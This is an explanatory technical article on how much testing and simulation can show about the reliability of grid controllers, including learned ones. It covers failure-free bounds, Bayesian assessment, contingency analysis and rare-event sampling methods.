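SAGEflex, a grid project in the applications programme, is run by a power systems group at the University of Oxford. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* explains that Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Together they could provide as much flexibility as several large power plants, but a single control centre could not handle the computing and communication needed to coordinate them. The group wants to coordinate them with many learned controllers that train together. It believes grid operators and the companies that manage such devices have not adopted this approach because it lacks safety guarantees. The project set out to develop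 test problems of increasing size, a software platform for training and comparing controllers, and a connection to ARIA's scheme for checking them.

PSAL Oxford lists two main outputs from 2026. Zhou and colleagues developed GradMAP, a method for coordinating large numbers of devices while accounting for network limits and uncertainty. Zhou and Morstyn used reinforcement learning to adjust the power limits of processors in AI data centres so that the centres can help stabilise the grid's frequency. The group describes both as advances in control and mentions no formal guarantee for either.

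## How much failure-free testing supports a claimed failure rate

A controller that has run for a long time without failing is probably reliable, and a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how often it could still fail. The calculation requires no knowledge of how the controller works, so it applies to a governor, a conventional program or a neural network. But supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of trials, and the calculation's assumptions often don't hold for power grids.

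### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a controller fails with the same unknown probability p in every trial, and that the trials are independent, so the outcome of one does not change the odds of the next. A trial might be one decision, or one occasion on which a relay has to act. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, this chance is tiny, so a clean record is evidence against large values of p. By convention, engineers rule out any value that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

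p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 1,000 failure-free trials, the exact bound is 0.00299 and the approximation is 0.003.

If failures can happen at any moment, at a rate λ, the chance of running for a time t without failure is e^(−λt). The same reasoning gives an upper bound of 3/t on λ, so to support a claim that the rate is below some value, a system has to run without failing for about 3 divided by that value.

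Here, 95% confidence means that a controller with a failure rate worse than claimed has less than a 5% chance of passing the test. The probability that a controller that passed meets the claim need not be 95%, because it also depends on what share of the controllers entering the test are bad. With no failures in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. One failure in n trials raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

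| Claim | Failure-free record needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures an hour | 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years |
| Fewer than 0.1 supply shortfalls a year | 30 years |
| Less than a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure per decision, with a decision every five minutes | 3 million decisions, or about 28.5 years |

The first claim is a common requirement for catastrophic failures in airliners. It is this strict because airlines fly many aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Supporting the claim by testing 1,000 copies of the system in parallel would still take 342 years without a failure.

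A supply shortfall occurs when the available power plants cannot meet demand. A grid with a true rate of 0.1 shortfalls a year would average three in 30 years and have only a 5% chance of none. Even a grid with one-tenth that rate would have a 26% chance of at least one shortfall, and so of failing the test. Owners also replace many of their plants over three decades, so the record would cover several different grids.

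A controller that acts every five minutes makes 12 × 24 × 365 = 105,120 decisions a year. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per decision, it would fail about 0.105 times a year. This is almost the same rate as in the shortfall example, so the wait is about as long.

### Attempts to shorten the wait

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined whether engineers could avoid such long tests. They first explained why software has a failure rate even though a program doesn't wear out and gives the same answer whenever the same situation recurs. The program's surroundings supply its inputs unpredictably, so the inputs that trigger its mistakes arrive at random. A trained neural network on a grid has a failure rate for the same reason.

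A system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing in a ten-hour mission would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would come after an average of 114 years.

One possible shortcut is to repair each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to this improvement and found that the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target. Finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program, because testing tends to reveal the common bugs early and the rare ones take much longer to appear.

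Another shortcut is to run three separately written programs and use the majority answer. If each fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict.

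Testing can't easily confirm that programs fail independently either. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the rate of joint failures by a factor of more than 300. A learned controller and a learned backup could also have joint failures that testing misses if both were trained on the same data or in the same simulator.

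Butler and Finelli found one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for their target drops to 1.3 years. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls receive ten or more inputs a second. A grid controller that acts every five minutes is much closer to the exception. Testing 3 million decisions at a tenth of a second each takes three and a half days. But only a simulator can run that fast, so the resulting bound applies to the simulated grid.

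### Even odds of lasting as long again

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem by asking what someone should believe about the future after a period without failure. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the person believes before the test, and updates it with the results. To represent near-ignorance, they treated all failure rates as equally plausible at the start. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability density of the rate λ is then t₀ × e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival chance e^(−λt) over this distribution gives

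chance of surviving a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The chance is one half when t equals t₀, so a controller that has run for a year without failure has an even chance of running another year without failure, and one chance in eleven of running another ten.

This is consistent with the zero-failure bound, because the same distribution gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/t₀, and at a rate just below that bound, a failure in the next period of length t₀ would still be very likely.

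Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that their starting point was unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a system before testing it. So they asked what prior belief would justify claiming even odds that a system will last a million hours after a failure-free test of only a thousand. In one of their examples, the engineer had to believe before the test that the system had a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to 50%, so nearly all of the final confidence came from the prior.

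Even a perfect record on several earlier projects does not justify a strong prior that a new system will be ultra-reliable. If a development method has met its target on all of n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will do so next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which leaves far too much doubt for an ultra-reliable system. Software projects also differ in ways that nobody knows how to measure.

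They think it is better to design the surroundings so that no single program has to be ultra-reliable. British nuclear guidance at the time did not allow engineers to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software. (A demand is an occasion when the system has to act.) By the zero-failure bound, 30,000 failure-free test demands could support that figure.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that another part of the standard says such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

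### The same arithmetic on the road

The amount of testing a self-driving car needs depends strongly on the kind of failure. In the United States, human driving led to 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers.

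| What the test has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| A rate lower than that of human drivers, if the cars are really 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. No fleet that large existed in 2016. Doubling the number of cars would halve the time.

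The comparison with human drivers takes so much longer because chance variation can easily hide a 20% difference. Kalra and Paddock wanted an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real. At the improved rate, about 99 people would die during the 11 billion miles. Detecting an improvement of only 5% would take 215 billion miles. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) argue for formal proofs partly because testing self-driving cars this way is impractical.

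Grid engineers can count minor failures much sooner than severe ones. If a controller lets a voltage stray outside its limits several times a year, a year or two of operation will probably reveal it. A rate of one blackout every 50 years is much harder to rule out. A low rate of minor failures is encouraging, but it doesn't limit how high the blackout rate could be unless engineers can show how the two are related.

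### Adding prior evidence

Most controllers undergo design reviews, simulations or proofs before they go into service, and this evidence is worth using. However, experts find it hard to express their knowledge as a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that requires only the expert's confidence that the failure probability per demand is at most some value y. The method, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with that confidence.

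Call the expert's doubt x, so that the confidence is 1 − x. Before any tests, the worst possibility is that the failure probability is exactly y if the expert is right, and 1 if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then

(1 − x) × y + x = x + y − xy.

This is very pessimistic. To claim a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure that the true probability is below 1 in 10,000.

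Even a few tests help a lot, because a system that always fails would fail the first one. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that the failure probability is at most 0.0005. Before testing, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 0.0105. After 50 failure-free demands, it falls to 0.00057. In the least favourable prior, the remaining 1% of belief is now at a failure probability of about 0.02. A system that bad would still do considerable harm and would have had a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests.

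The conclusion depends heavily on the expert's opinion. Someone starting from near-ignorance would put the chance of failure after the same 50 tests at 1 in 52, which is 34 times higher. If the expert should have been only 90% sure, the calculation would not reveal the mistake. The method does at least express the opinion as a single number that a regulator can challenge, and it adds no favourable assumptions beyond the expert's own.

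Worst-case reasoning can also be too cautious. In the example, the answer never falls below 0.0005, however many tests the system passes, because the worst case always places the failure probability at the expert's limit. Bishop and colleagues found that the answer can fall below 0.0005 if the expert gives some chance, however small, that the system has no faults. Enough failure-free demands then raise this chance as close to certainty as desired. A proof can justify such a belief about a particular kind of failure. For example, the earlier proof about line overloads on the 57-bus grid supports a failure probability of zero for that kind of failure, but only within the proof's model.

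The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for the next demand may not be conservative for surviving the next thousand, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation. The later paper *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) states that these worst-case priors are tools for calculation and do not represent the assessor's actual beliefs.

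When Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, was being licensed in the early 1990s, the plan required its shutdown software to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler hardware backup. Regulators accepted the revised figure based on the development process and extensive analysis of the software. Testers only later ran enough realistic demands to support it statistically, which takes about 4,600 demands without failure at 99% confidence.

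### Dependent trials and unnoticed failures

Consecutive decisions on a grid are far from independent. Demand and weather change little in five minutes, so a controller that handles one decision badly will probably handle the next one badly too. In an extreme case, it gets either all 288 decisions in a day right or all of them wrong. The 28.5 years in the earlier example then contain about 10,400 independent trials rather than 3 million, and the upper bound on the chance of failure per decision rises by a factor of 288, to 0.00029.

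The bound on bad days is still about 0.105 a year, because the controller has gone 28.5 years without one. It is therefore safer to state the claim in separate failure episodes than in individual decisions. But running 30 controllers on the same grid for one year doesn't provide the same evidence as a 30-year record, because they all operate through the same summer. Equipment outages also tend to cluster, as blackout records show.

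An assessor who doubts that the tests are statistically independent can include that doubt in the calculation. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) does this with conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence that would result from any prior consistent with the assessor's stated knowledge.

The bound also assumes that someone notices every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them at random, a clean record of n trials gives a bound of 6/n. If monitoring never catches a certain type of failure, a clean record gives no bound for that type. Failures can easily go unnoticed on a grid, because spare capacity can keep a mistake from causing an outage. For example, a controller might spend an hour operating the grid in a state where it couldn't survive the loss of a particular line. If the line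 stays in service, customers notice nothing and the log records a success. To catch such failures, engineers have to check each decision against the N-1 criterion in a model.

Sometimes engineers know that failures occurred but not which type they were. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. For two failures and two possible types, the calculation covers the cases in which none, one or both of the failures were of the first type.

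### When use differs from the tests

The tests must also resemble actual use. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and they can calculate how much it weakens the bound. Let q(s) be the share of tests in situation s, u(s) the share of actual use in that situation, and f(s) the chance that the controller fails there. Suppose that no situation is more than w times as common in use as in the tests, so that u(s) ≤ w × q(s) for every s. Then

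failure probability in use = Σ u(s) × f(s) ≤ w × Σ q(s) × f(s) = w × failure probability in the tests.

After n failure-free tests, the bound for actual use is therefore about 3w/n. If heatwaves make up 1% of the tests but 5% of use, and no other condition is more common in use than in the tests, w is 5. Three million failure-free tests then support a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure probability, rather than 10⁻⁶. The true failure probability is five times as high in use as in the tests only if all the controller's failures happen in heatwaves.

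If the tests never included a situation that occurs in use, no value of w is large enough, and the tests give no bound for that situation. If such situations make up 0.1% of use, or about nine hours a year, testing other situations cannot bring the overall bound below 0.001, because the controller might fail in every untested one.

A situation may be possible in the tests but so rare there that the bound is useless. In the earlier example, the chance that a random sample had twenty high demands at once was 10⁻²⁰. If hot weather causes this combination for one hour in 1,000, w is 10¹⁷.

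Engineers can guard against this by drawing half of the tests from the situations expected in use and choosing the other half to be difficult. No situation can then be more than twice as common in use as in the tests, so w is at most 2. This only works if they know what to expect in use, and past records may not include conditions like those in next summer's heatwave. The calculation also assumes that a controller is as likely to fail in a given situation during testing as in use, which may be false if a simulator is inaccurate.

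Engineers can estimate a separate failure rate for each type of situation. *CUBICS* (2026) does this for machine-learning components in safety-relevant systems and weights each estimate by how often the situation occurs in use. A simple version uses the zero-failure bound. Suppose a grid controller passes 100,000 tests in ordinary weather and 1,000 in heatwaves, without a failure. The upper bounds on its failure rate are 0.00003 and 0.003, respectively. If heatwaves make up 1% of use, the combined bound is 0.00006, and if they make up 5%, it is 0.00018. Each separate bound has 95% confidence, so the combined one has at least 90%. If heatwaves become more or less common, engineers can recalculate the combined bound without new tests, as long as conditions within each category stay the same.

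### Updates and retraining

A failure-free test record applies only to the version of the controller that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse that fault might be. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. In some large systems, reliability eventually stops improving because further repairs are as likely to do harm as good.

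Retraining a neural network makes this problem worse. An engineer who changes one threshold in a relay can usually list the situations that the change affects. Retraining may adjust thousands of numbers and alter the network's response in situations unrelated to the reason for retraining. Unless engineers can show that the old and new networks behave similarly, they have to start counting failure-free tests again from zero.

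When a controller is updated frequently, operating experience alone cannot support strict claims about its failure rate. A controller that acts every five minutes and is retrained monthly makes about 8,760 decisions before the next version replaces it. A month without failure gives an upper bound on the failure probability of 0.00034 per decision, which would still allow about 36 failures a year.

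Discarding all earlier evidence may be too strict, though. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) used conservative Bayesian inference to give the old evidence partial credit. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions. They assumed 80% confidence that its failure probability was below 10⁻⁴ in each season, and 90% confidence that summer was no more dangerous than winter. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the confidence that the summer failure probability was below 10⁻³ was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raised it to 89.9%.

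The 1,000 winter scenarios were worth about as much as 120 more in summer. More winter driving would add less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether the two seasons are comparable. As in the earlier examples, most of the final confidence came from the starting assumptions. The method also assumes that the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates for future work.

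For a retrained grid controller, engineers can directly measure how similar the old and new versions are by giving both the same inputs. If the two make different decisions in a fraction d of the situations that occur in use, the new version's failure probability is at most the old version's plus d times the new version's probability of failure in those situations. This is because, where the two agree, the new version fails only if the old one would have.

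If the old version has a failure-rate bound of 10⁻⁶ and the two versions decide differently in 2% of situations, the new version needs a bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵ in that 2% to add no more than another 10⁻⁶. This takes 60,000 failure-free trials in those situations instead of 3 million overall. The trials have to include the situations the new controller would create, because different decisions lead the grid into different operating states.

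## Simulation: contingency studies, random sampling and the search for rare failures

Running tens of thousands of trials in chosen situations is practical only in a simulator. Engineers use simulators to test a system against lists of known dangers, to estimate how often failures occur, and to search for failures that nobody has listed.

### Checking the loss of one component

Steady-state contingency analysis calculates where power would flow once the grid has settled after losing a component. Its inputs are the operating state, the electrical properties of the lines and transformers, and the limits of the equipment. A computer removes one component from the model and solves the power-flow equations, which require the power entering each bus to equal the power leaving it. The unknowns are the voltage and angle at every bus. A common linear version fixes the voltages and sets the flow from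 bus i to bus j at

(θi − θj) / x,

where θ is the angle at each bus and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current.

A case passes if every flow stays within the equipment's emergency rating and every voltage stays within its permitted range. Suppose three identical lines carry 900 MW into a city, and each has an emergency rating of 400 MW. If one tripped, the other two would carry 450 MW each, so this operating state fails the N-1 criterion. Operators would have to reduce the total flow to 800 MW before any line trips.

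Control-room software typically repeats the analysis on a schedule, such as every 5 or 10 minutes, or when an event or an operator triggers it, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026). EPRI, an American research institute, wrote the review under contract to the Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa. On the morning of the 2025 blackout, operators carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control. EPRI points out that rapid switching can outpace such software, so that the grid has already changed by the time the results appear. The published reports on the blackout do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

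### The seconds after a fault

After a disturbance, a grid may fail to reach a steady state even if an acceptable one exists. Time-domain simulation therefore computes the grid's response in small time steps. It solves the swing equation for each generator and similar equations for governors, voltage regulators and inverter controls, together with the power-flow equations for the network. The engineer must specify the disturbance, such as a short circuit at a certain bus that relays clear after a tenth of a second by opening a line.

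During a nearby short circuit, a generator can deliver hardly any power, but its turbine keeps driving it, so it speeds up. By the earlier formula for the rate of change of frequency, a fully loaded generator with H = 4 s on a 60 Hz grid gains 7.5 Hz per second. After t seconds, its angle has advanced by 1,350 × t² degrees, or about 14 degrees after 0.1 seconds and 122 after 0.3 seconds. If the angle gets too far ahead, the rest of the grid cannot pull the generator back into step. The longest fault the grid can withstand is called the critical clearing time, and the safety margin is the difference between this time and the time the relays take.

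The simulation passes if the generators stay in step, the oscillations die away, and voltage and frequency recover within set limits and times.

### Too many combinations to check

A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion triples.

| Components lost | Cases | Computing time at 0.4 seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10,000 | 67 minutes |
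| Two | About 50 million | 231 days |
| Three | About 1.7 × 10¹¹ | About 2,100 years |

A thousand processors could simulate the pairs in under six hours, but would need about two years for the triples. All these cases cover a single operating state, and a year contains 8,760 hourly states.

Engineers therefore check the loss of each component on its own and only some combinations of losses. Planners often choose pairs with an obvious reason to fail together, such as two lines on the same towers, and study them at peak demand and in a few other operating states. Researchers often choose combinations at random. *Adaptive Network Response to Line Failures in Power Systems* (2020) simulated the loss of each line on its own in a 118-bus grid under 100 patterns of demand. For each of 15 patterns, it also simulated the loss of 3,000 pairs and 5,000 triples of lines. The grid has about 17,000 pairs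 and a million triples, so the sample for each pattern covered roughly a sixth of the pairs and 0.5% of the triples.

A random sample can miss the rare combinations of failures that cause blackouts. *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry* (Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein, 2014) used a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, adjusted to survive the loss of any one of them. Its simplified simulator took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds per case on a laptop. An exhaustive check of the 4.2 million possible pairs of losses found 540 that caused a blackout of at least 5% of demand, or about one in 7,800. A random sample of 5,000 pairs would be slightly more likely than not to contain none of them.

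The researchers could not check all four billion triples of outages, so they searched for dangerous ones. They started with 80 random outages, which usually cause a large blackout, and tried random sets of 40 of them until one still caused a large blackout. They continued down to five outages, then checked every combination of those five, starting with the pairs. Each success took about 47 simulations. The search found the same combinations more and more often, and they used the rate of repetition to estimate that about 64,000 dangerous triples contained no dangerous pair. The same method had correctly estimated the number of dangerous pairs.

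Studying only peak demand can also miss dangerous cases. On a smaller test grid, Rezaei and colleagues found that the risk of very large blackouts was highest at about 70% of the reference demand. The cheapest plants were far from the customers, and at that level important lines ran closer to their limits. At higher demand, local plants supplied more of the power.

### Random sampling and supply shortfalls

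Contingency analysis determines whether the grid would survive a given loss, but not how likely the loss is. Planners need probabilities to decide how many power plants to build. Their usual measure is the loss-of-load expectation, the expected number of days or hours a year in which available generation falls short of demand. A common target is 0.1 days a year, or one day in ten years.

Suppose that three 100 MW units serve a demand of 200 MW, and each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others. There is a shortfall when at least two units are out:

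3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725.

Over 365 days, this comes to about 2.6 days a year, or 26 times the target.

If there is also a 1% chance each day that a shared cause, such as a frozen fuel supply, stops all three units, the daily probability becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 = 0.0172, or about 6.3 days a year. Without the shared cause, two more units of the same kind would reduce the figure to 0.01 days a year, well within the target. If the shared cause stops the new units too, the figure stays above 3.6 days a year however many units the owner adds. Real outages tend to cluster, so a study that assumes independence can be badly wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

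A real grid has hundreds of units, and its demand and renewable output vary with the weather, so planners usually rely on random sampling, also called Monte Carlo simulation. For each simulated day, the computer draws a random number for each unit to determine whether it is available, adds up the available capacity and compares it with demand. The estimated probability of a shortfall is the share of simulated days that have one.

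The accuracy of the estimate depends on how many failures the simulation produces. If the true probability is p, the number of failures in N independent runs has a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)). Dividing by the expected number, N × p, gives the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (p × N)).

The three-unit example needs about 13,700 simulated days for a relative error of 10%. A grid that just meets the target of 0.1 days a year needs about 365,000 days, or 1,000 years, which is still easy when simulating each day takes a fraction of a millisecond. For p = 10⁻⁶, the same accuracy takes about 10⁸ runs. At 0.4 seconds per run, one computer would need 15 months.

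### Importance sampling

Most of those runs are wasted, because nothing goes wrong in them. Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let f be the true probability of a simulated case and g the probability with which the altered simulation produces it. Each case gets a weight w = f / g, and the estimate is

(1/N) × Σ w × I,

where I is 1 if the case is a failure and 0 if it is not.

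In the three-unit example without the shared cause, suppose the simulation makes each unit unavailable half the time instead of 5%. A day on which only two particular units are out has a true probability of 0.05² × 0.95 = 0.002375 and a simulated probability of 0.125, so its weight is 0.019. A day with all three out has a weight of 0.001. Three-eighths of the simulated days have exactly two units out and one-eighth have all three out, so the average is 0.375 × 0.019 + 0.125 × 0.001 = 0.00725, which is the correct answer. A relative error of 10% now takes about 160 runs instead of 13,700.

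Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, applied importance sampling to cascades, in which one outage overloads other equipment and causes more outages. At each stage of a cascade, they multiplied every component's outage probability by a factor such as 1.5 and tracked the weight needed to correct for the change. On a 300-bus test grid, 50,000 plain simulations produced no blackout above 1,000 MW. With importance sampling, 2,000 simulations produced blackouts of up to 1,400 MW, with an estimated probability near 10⁻⁸. For smaller blackouts, the two methods gave almost the same probabilities.

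The factor needs careful tuning. Doubling the outage probabilities produced blackouts of more than 2,000 MW, but made the estimates for losses below 600 MW less precise than those from plain sampling. Guo and colleagues accepted this because they were mainly interested in large blackouts.

When the equations are simple enough, a simulation can sample only failures. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, estimated how often random changes in supply and demand would push the angle between two connected buses past a limit. Their model of the Polish grid had 5,772 such constraints. For each sample, they picked one constraint at random, in proportion to its chance of being broken, and drew random conditions that broke it. Adding up the probabilities for all the constraints would overcount conditions that break more than one, so they multiplied the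 total by the average of 1/S, where S is the number of constraints that a sample breaks.

With an angle limit of 45 degrees, the probability came to 3.7 × 10⁻²³, with a relative error of 0.24% after 10,000 samples. Plain sampling would need about 5 × 10²⁷ runs for this accuracy. But the small relative error applies only to the model, which assumes linear power flow and bell-shaped random variation. Nobody knows the behaviour of a real grid well enough to rule out other causes down to probabilities anywhere near 10⁻²³. The result is also very sensitive to the angle limit, with the probability rising to 0.002 at about 26 degrees.

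Importance sampling can also fail without warning if the altered simulation rarely reaches the important failures. Owen and colleagues tested another published method, which samples in random directions, on artificial problems whose answers they could bound. The method was extremely accurate in two dimensions, but in problems with up to 500 dimensions its estimates were usually too low, in one case by a factor of more than 10³⁰.

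### Splitting

Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and simulates more continuations of the runs that come closest to failure. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) describes how the computer copies each run that reaches an intermediate level and continues the copies with different random events. It copies them again if they reach the next level. On a grid, the levels could be 49.6, 49.4 and 49.2 Hz as the frequency falls towards failure at 49 Hz.

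If a tenth of the runs at each stage reach the next level, the estimated probability of failure after six stages is 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs per stage, this estimate takes 6,000 runs. Its relative error is at best about 23%, because the uncertainties of the six stages combine and copies of the same run resemble one another. Plain sampling would need about 18 million runs for the same accuracy.

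Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, used a related method called subset simulation. It generates new starting conditions from those that came closest to failure, instead of copying runs midway. They simulated a 9-bus grid with two wind farms and random wind speeds and demands. Each simulation included a short circuit lasting six cycles, or a tenth of a second, and they measured closeness to failure by the difference between that duration and the critical clearing time.

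They ran each method 100 times, using about 3,700 simulations per estimate. The relative error was 33% with subset simulation and 69% with plain sampling, and 22 of the 100 plain estimates were zero. A separate run of 100,000 plain simulations gave an estimate of about 0.0005 for the true probability. By the formula above, plain sampling would need around 19,000 simulations to match the 33% error, so subset simulation reduced the number of simulations needed by a factor of about five. The reduction should be larger for rarer failures.

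Most of the unstable cases involved unusually low demand at one bus, another danger that a study of peak demand would miss. Raising demand there, for example by charging a battery, made the grid much more robust against this fault.

Splitting needs intermediate levels that lead towards the failure. If a relay disconnects a plant as soon as the voltage crosses a threshold, a run can go from apparently safe to failed in one step. Levels based on frequency would not direct extra simulation to the runs approaching that voltage threshold.

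### Searching for failures

Engineers often want to find a failure so that they can repair it, and don't need to know its probability. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for any failure "falsification", and treats finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall probability of failure as separate tasks. For all three, the tester can treat the controller as a black box, supplying inputs and observing the results without examining how it works, so they are suitable for neural networks too large for the exact calculations described earlier.

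A falsification program needs a score that measures how close each run comes to failure. If the frequency has to stay above 49 Hz, the score can be the lowest frequency in the run minus 49. A run that dips to 49.3 Hz scores 0.3, and one that dips to 48.8 Hz fails with a score of −0.2. The program changes the disturbance slightly, runs the simulation again and usually keeps the change if the score falls. It occasionally keeps a change that raises the score, to avoid getting stuck at a local minimum.

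Simulating a large neural network thousands of times is slow. *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a linear approximation of each learned controller to search for safety violations. The method also alternates between safety requirements, because a search tends to keep finding violations of the requirement that is easiest to violate and miss violations of the others. On eight publicly available control systems, it found a first violation 12.8 times faster on average than a leading tool.

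However, a failure may be too unlikely to be worth fixing. Any grid will black out if enough lines fail at once, and no self-driving car can avoid every oncoming driver who swerves at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues applied it to aircraft in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbance at each time step, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's manoeuvre, and is rewarded for choosing likely disturbances and for reaching a failure. If the reward for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability, these rewards add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the program learns to cause a failure through the most likely sequence it can find.

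Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. They also ran the method on a new and an old system at once, looking for encounters that only the new one would handle badly. Grid engineers could use this kind of comparison after retraining a controller. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) extends adaptive stress testing to ships.

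Grid researchers have developed similar ideas. *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes "instanton" methods, which calculate the most probable route to an extreme event such as a cascading failure. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021), researchers trained an adversary in simulation to find damaging actions against a learned grid controller, then used it to train a more robust controller.

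### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no failure doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate. The earlier bound of 3/n requires test situations drawn at random from those in actual use, whereas a search chooses each input based on earlier results. It might run 10,000 variations of one heatwave and never test the windy nights on which the controller fails. The correction for differences between tests and use can't make the bound valid, because the search may have had no chance of selecting those nights.

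A search that finds no failures is still some evidence that a controller is sound, if engineers know how reliably the search detects faults. They could measure this by running it on controllers with planted faults. If it detects nine out of ten, finding nothing in a new controller lowers the odds of a similar fault tenfold. Engineers would still learn little about faults unlike the planted ones, or about how often a remaining fault would cause a failure.

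A successful search doesn't give the overall failure probability either. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and miss the others. Estimating the probability takes more work, but *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) notes that doing so also produces a range of failures, including the most likely.

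Rezaei and colleagues were able to derive a probability estimate from their search because they had also estimated how many dangerous combinations exist. For each combination they found, they multiplied together the outage probabilities of its components and the size of the blackout. They then summed these products and scaled the total up to include combinations they had not found. This gives an average loss of demand over time, in kilowatts.

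| Simulations | 95% interval from the search | 95% interval from plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50.07–50.36 kW | 44.54–62.84 kW |
| 20 million | 50.46–50.49 kW | 48.34–52.29 kW |

The search was more than 100 times faster than plain sampling. Its results suggested that halving the outage probabilities of just three lines would reduce the risk by a third. But the narrow intervals cover only sampling error. Outage rates for the Polish lines were not available, so the researchers assigned them at random to match those of another test grid, and assumed the initial outages were independent. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) later used the same search to study outages that tend to occur together.

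### How much detail the simulator needs

The simulator in the Polish study also left out voltage collapse, generators losing step and hidden faults in protection relays. More realistic simulators include such effects, but they take longer to run.

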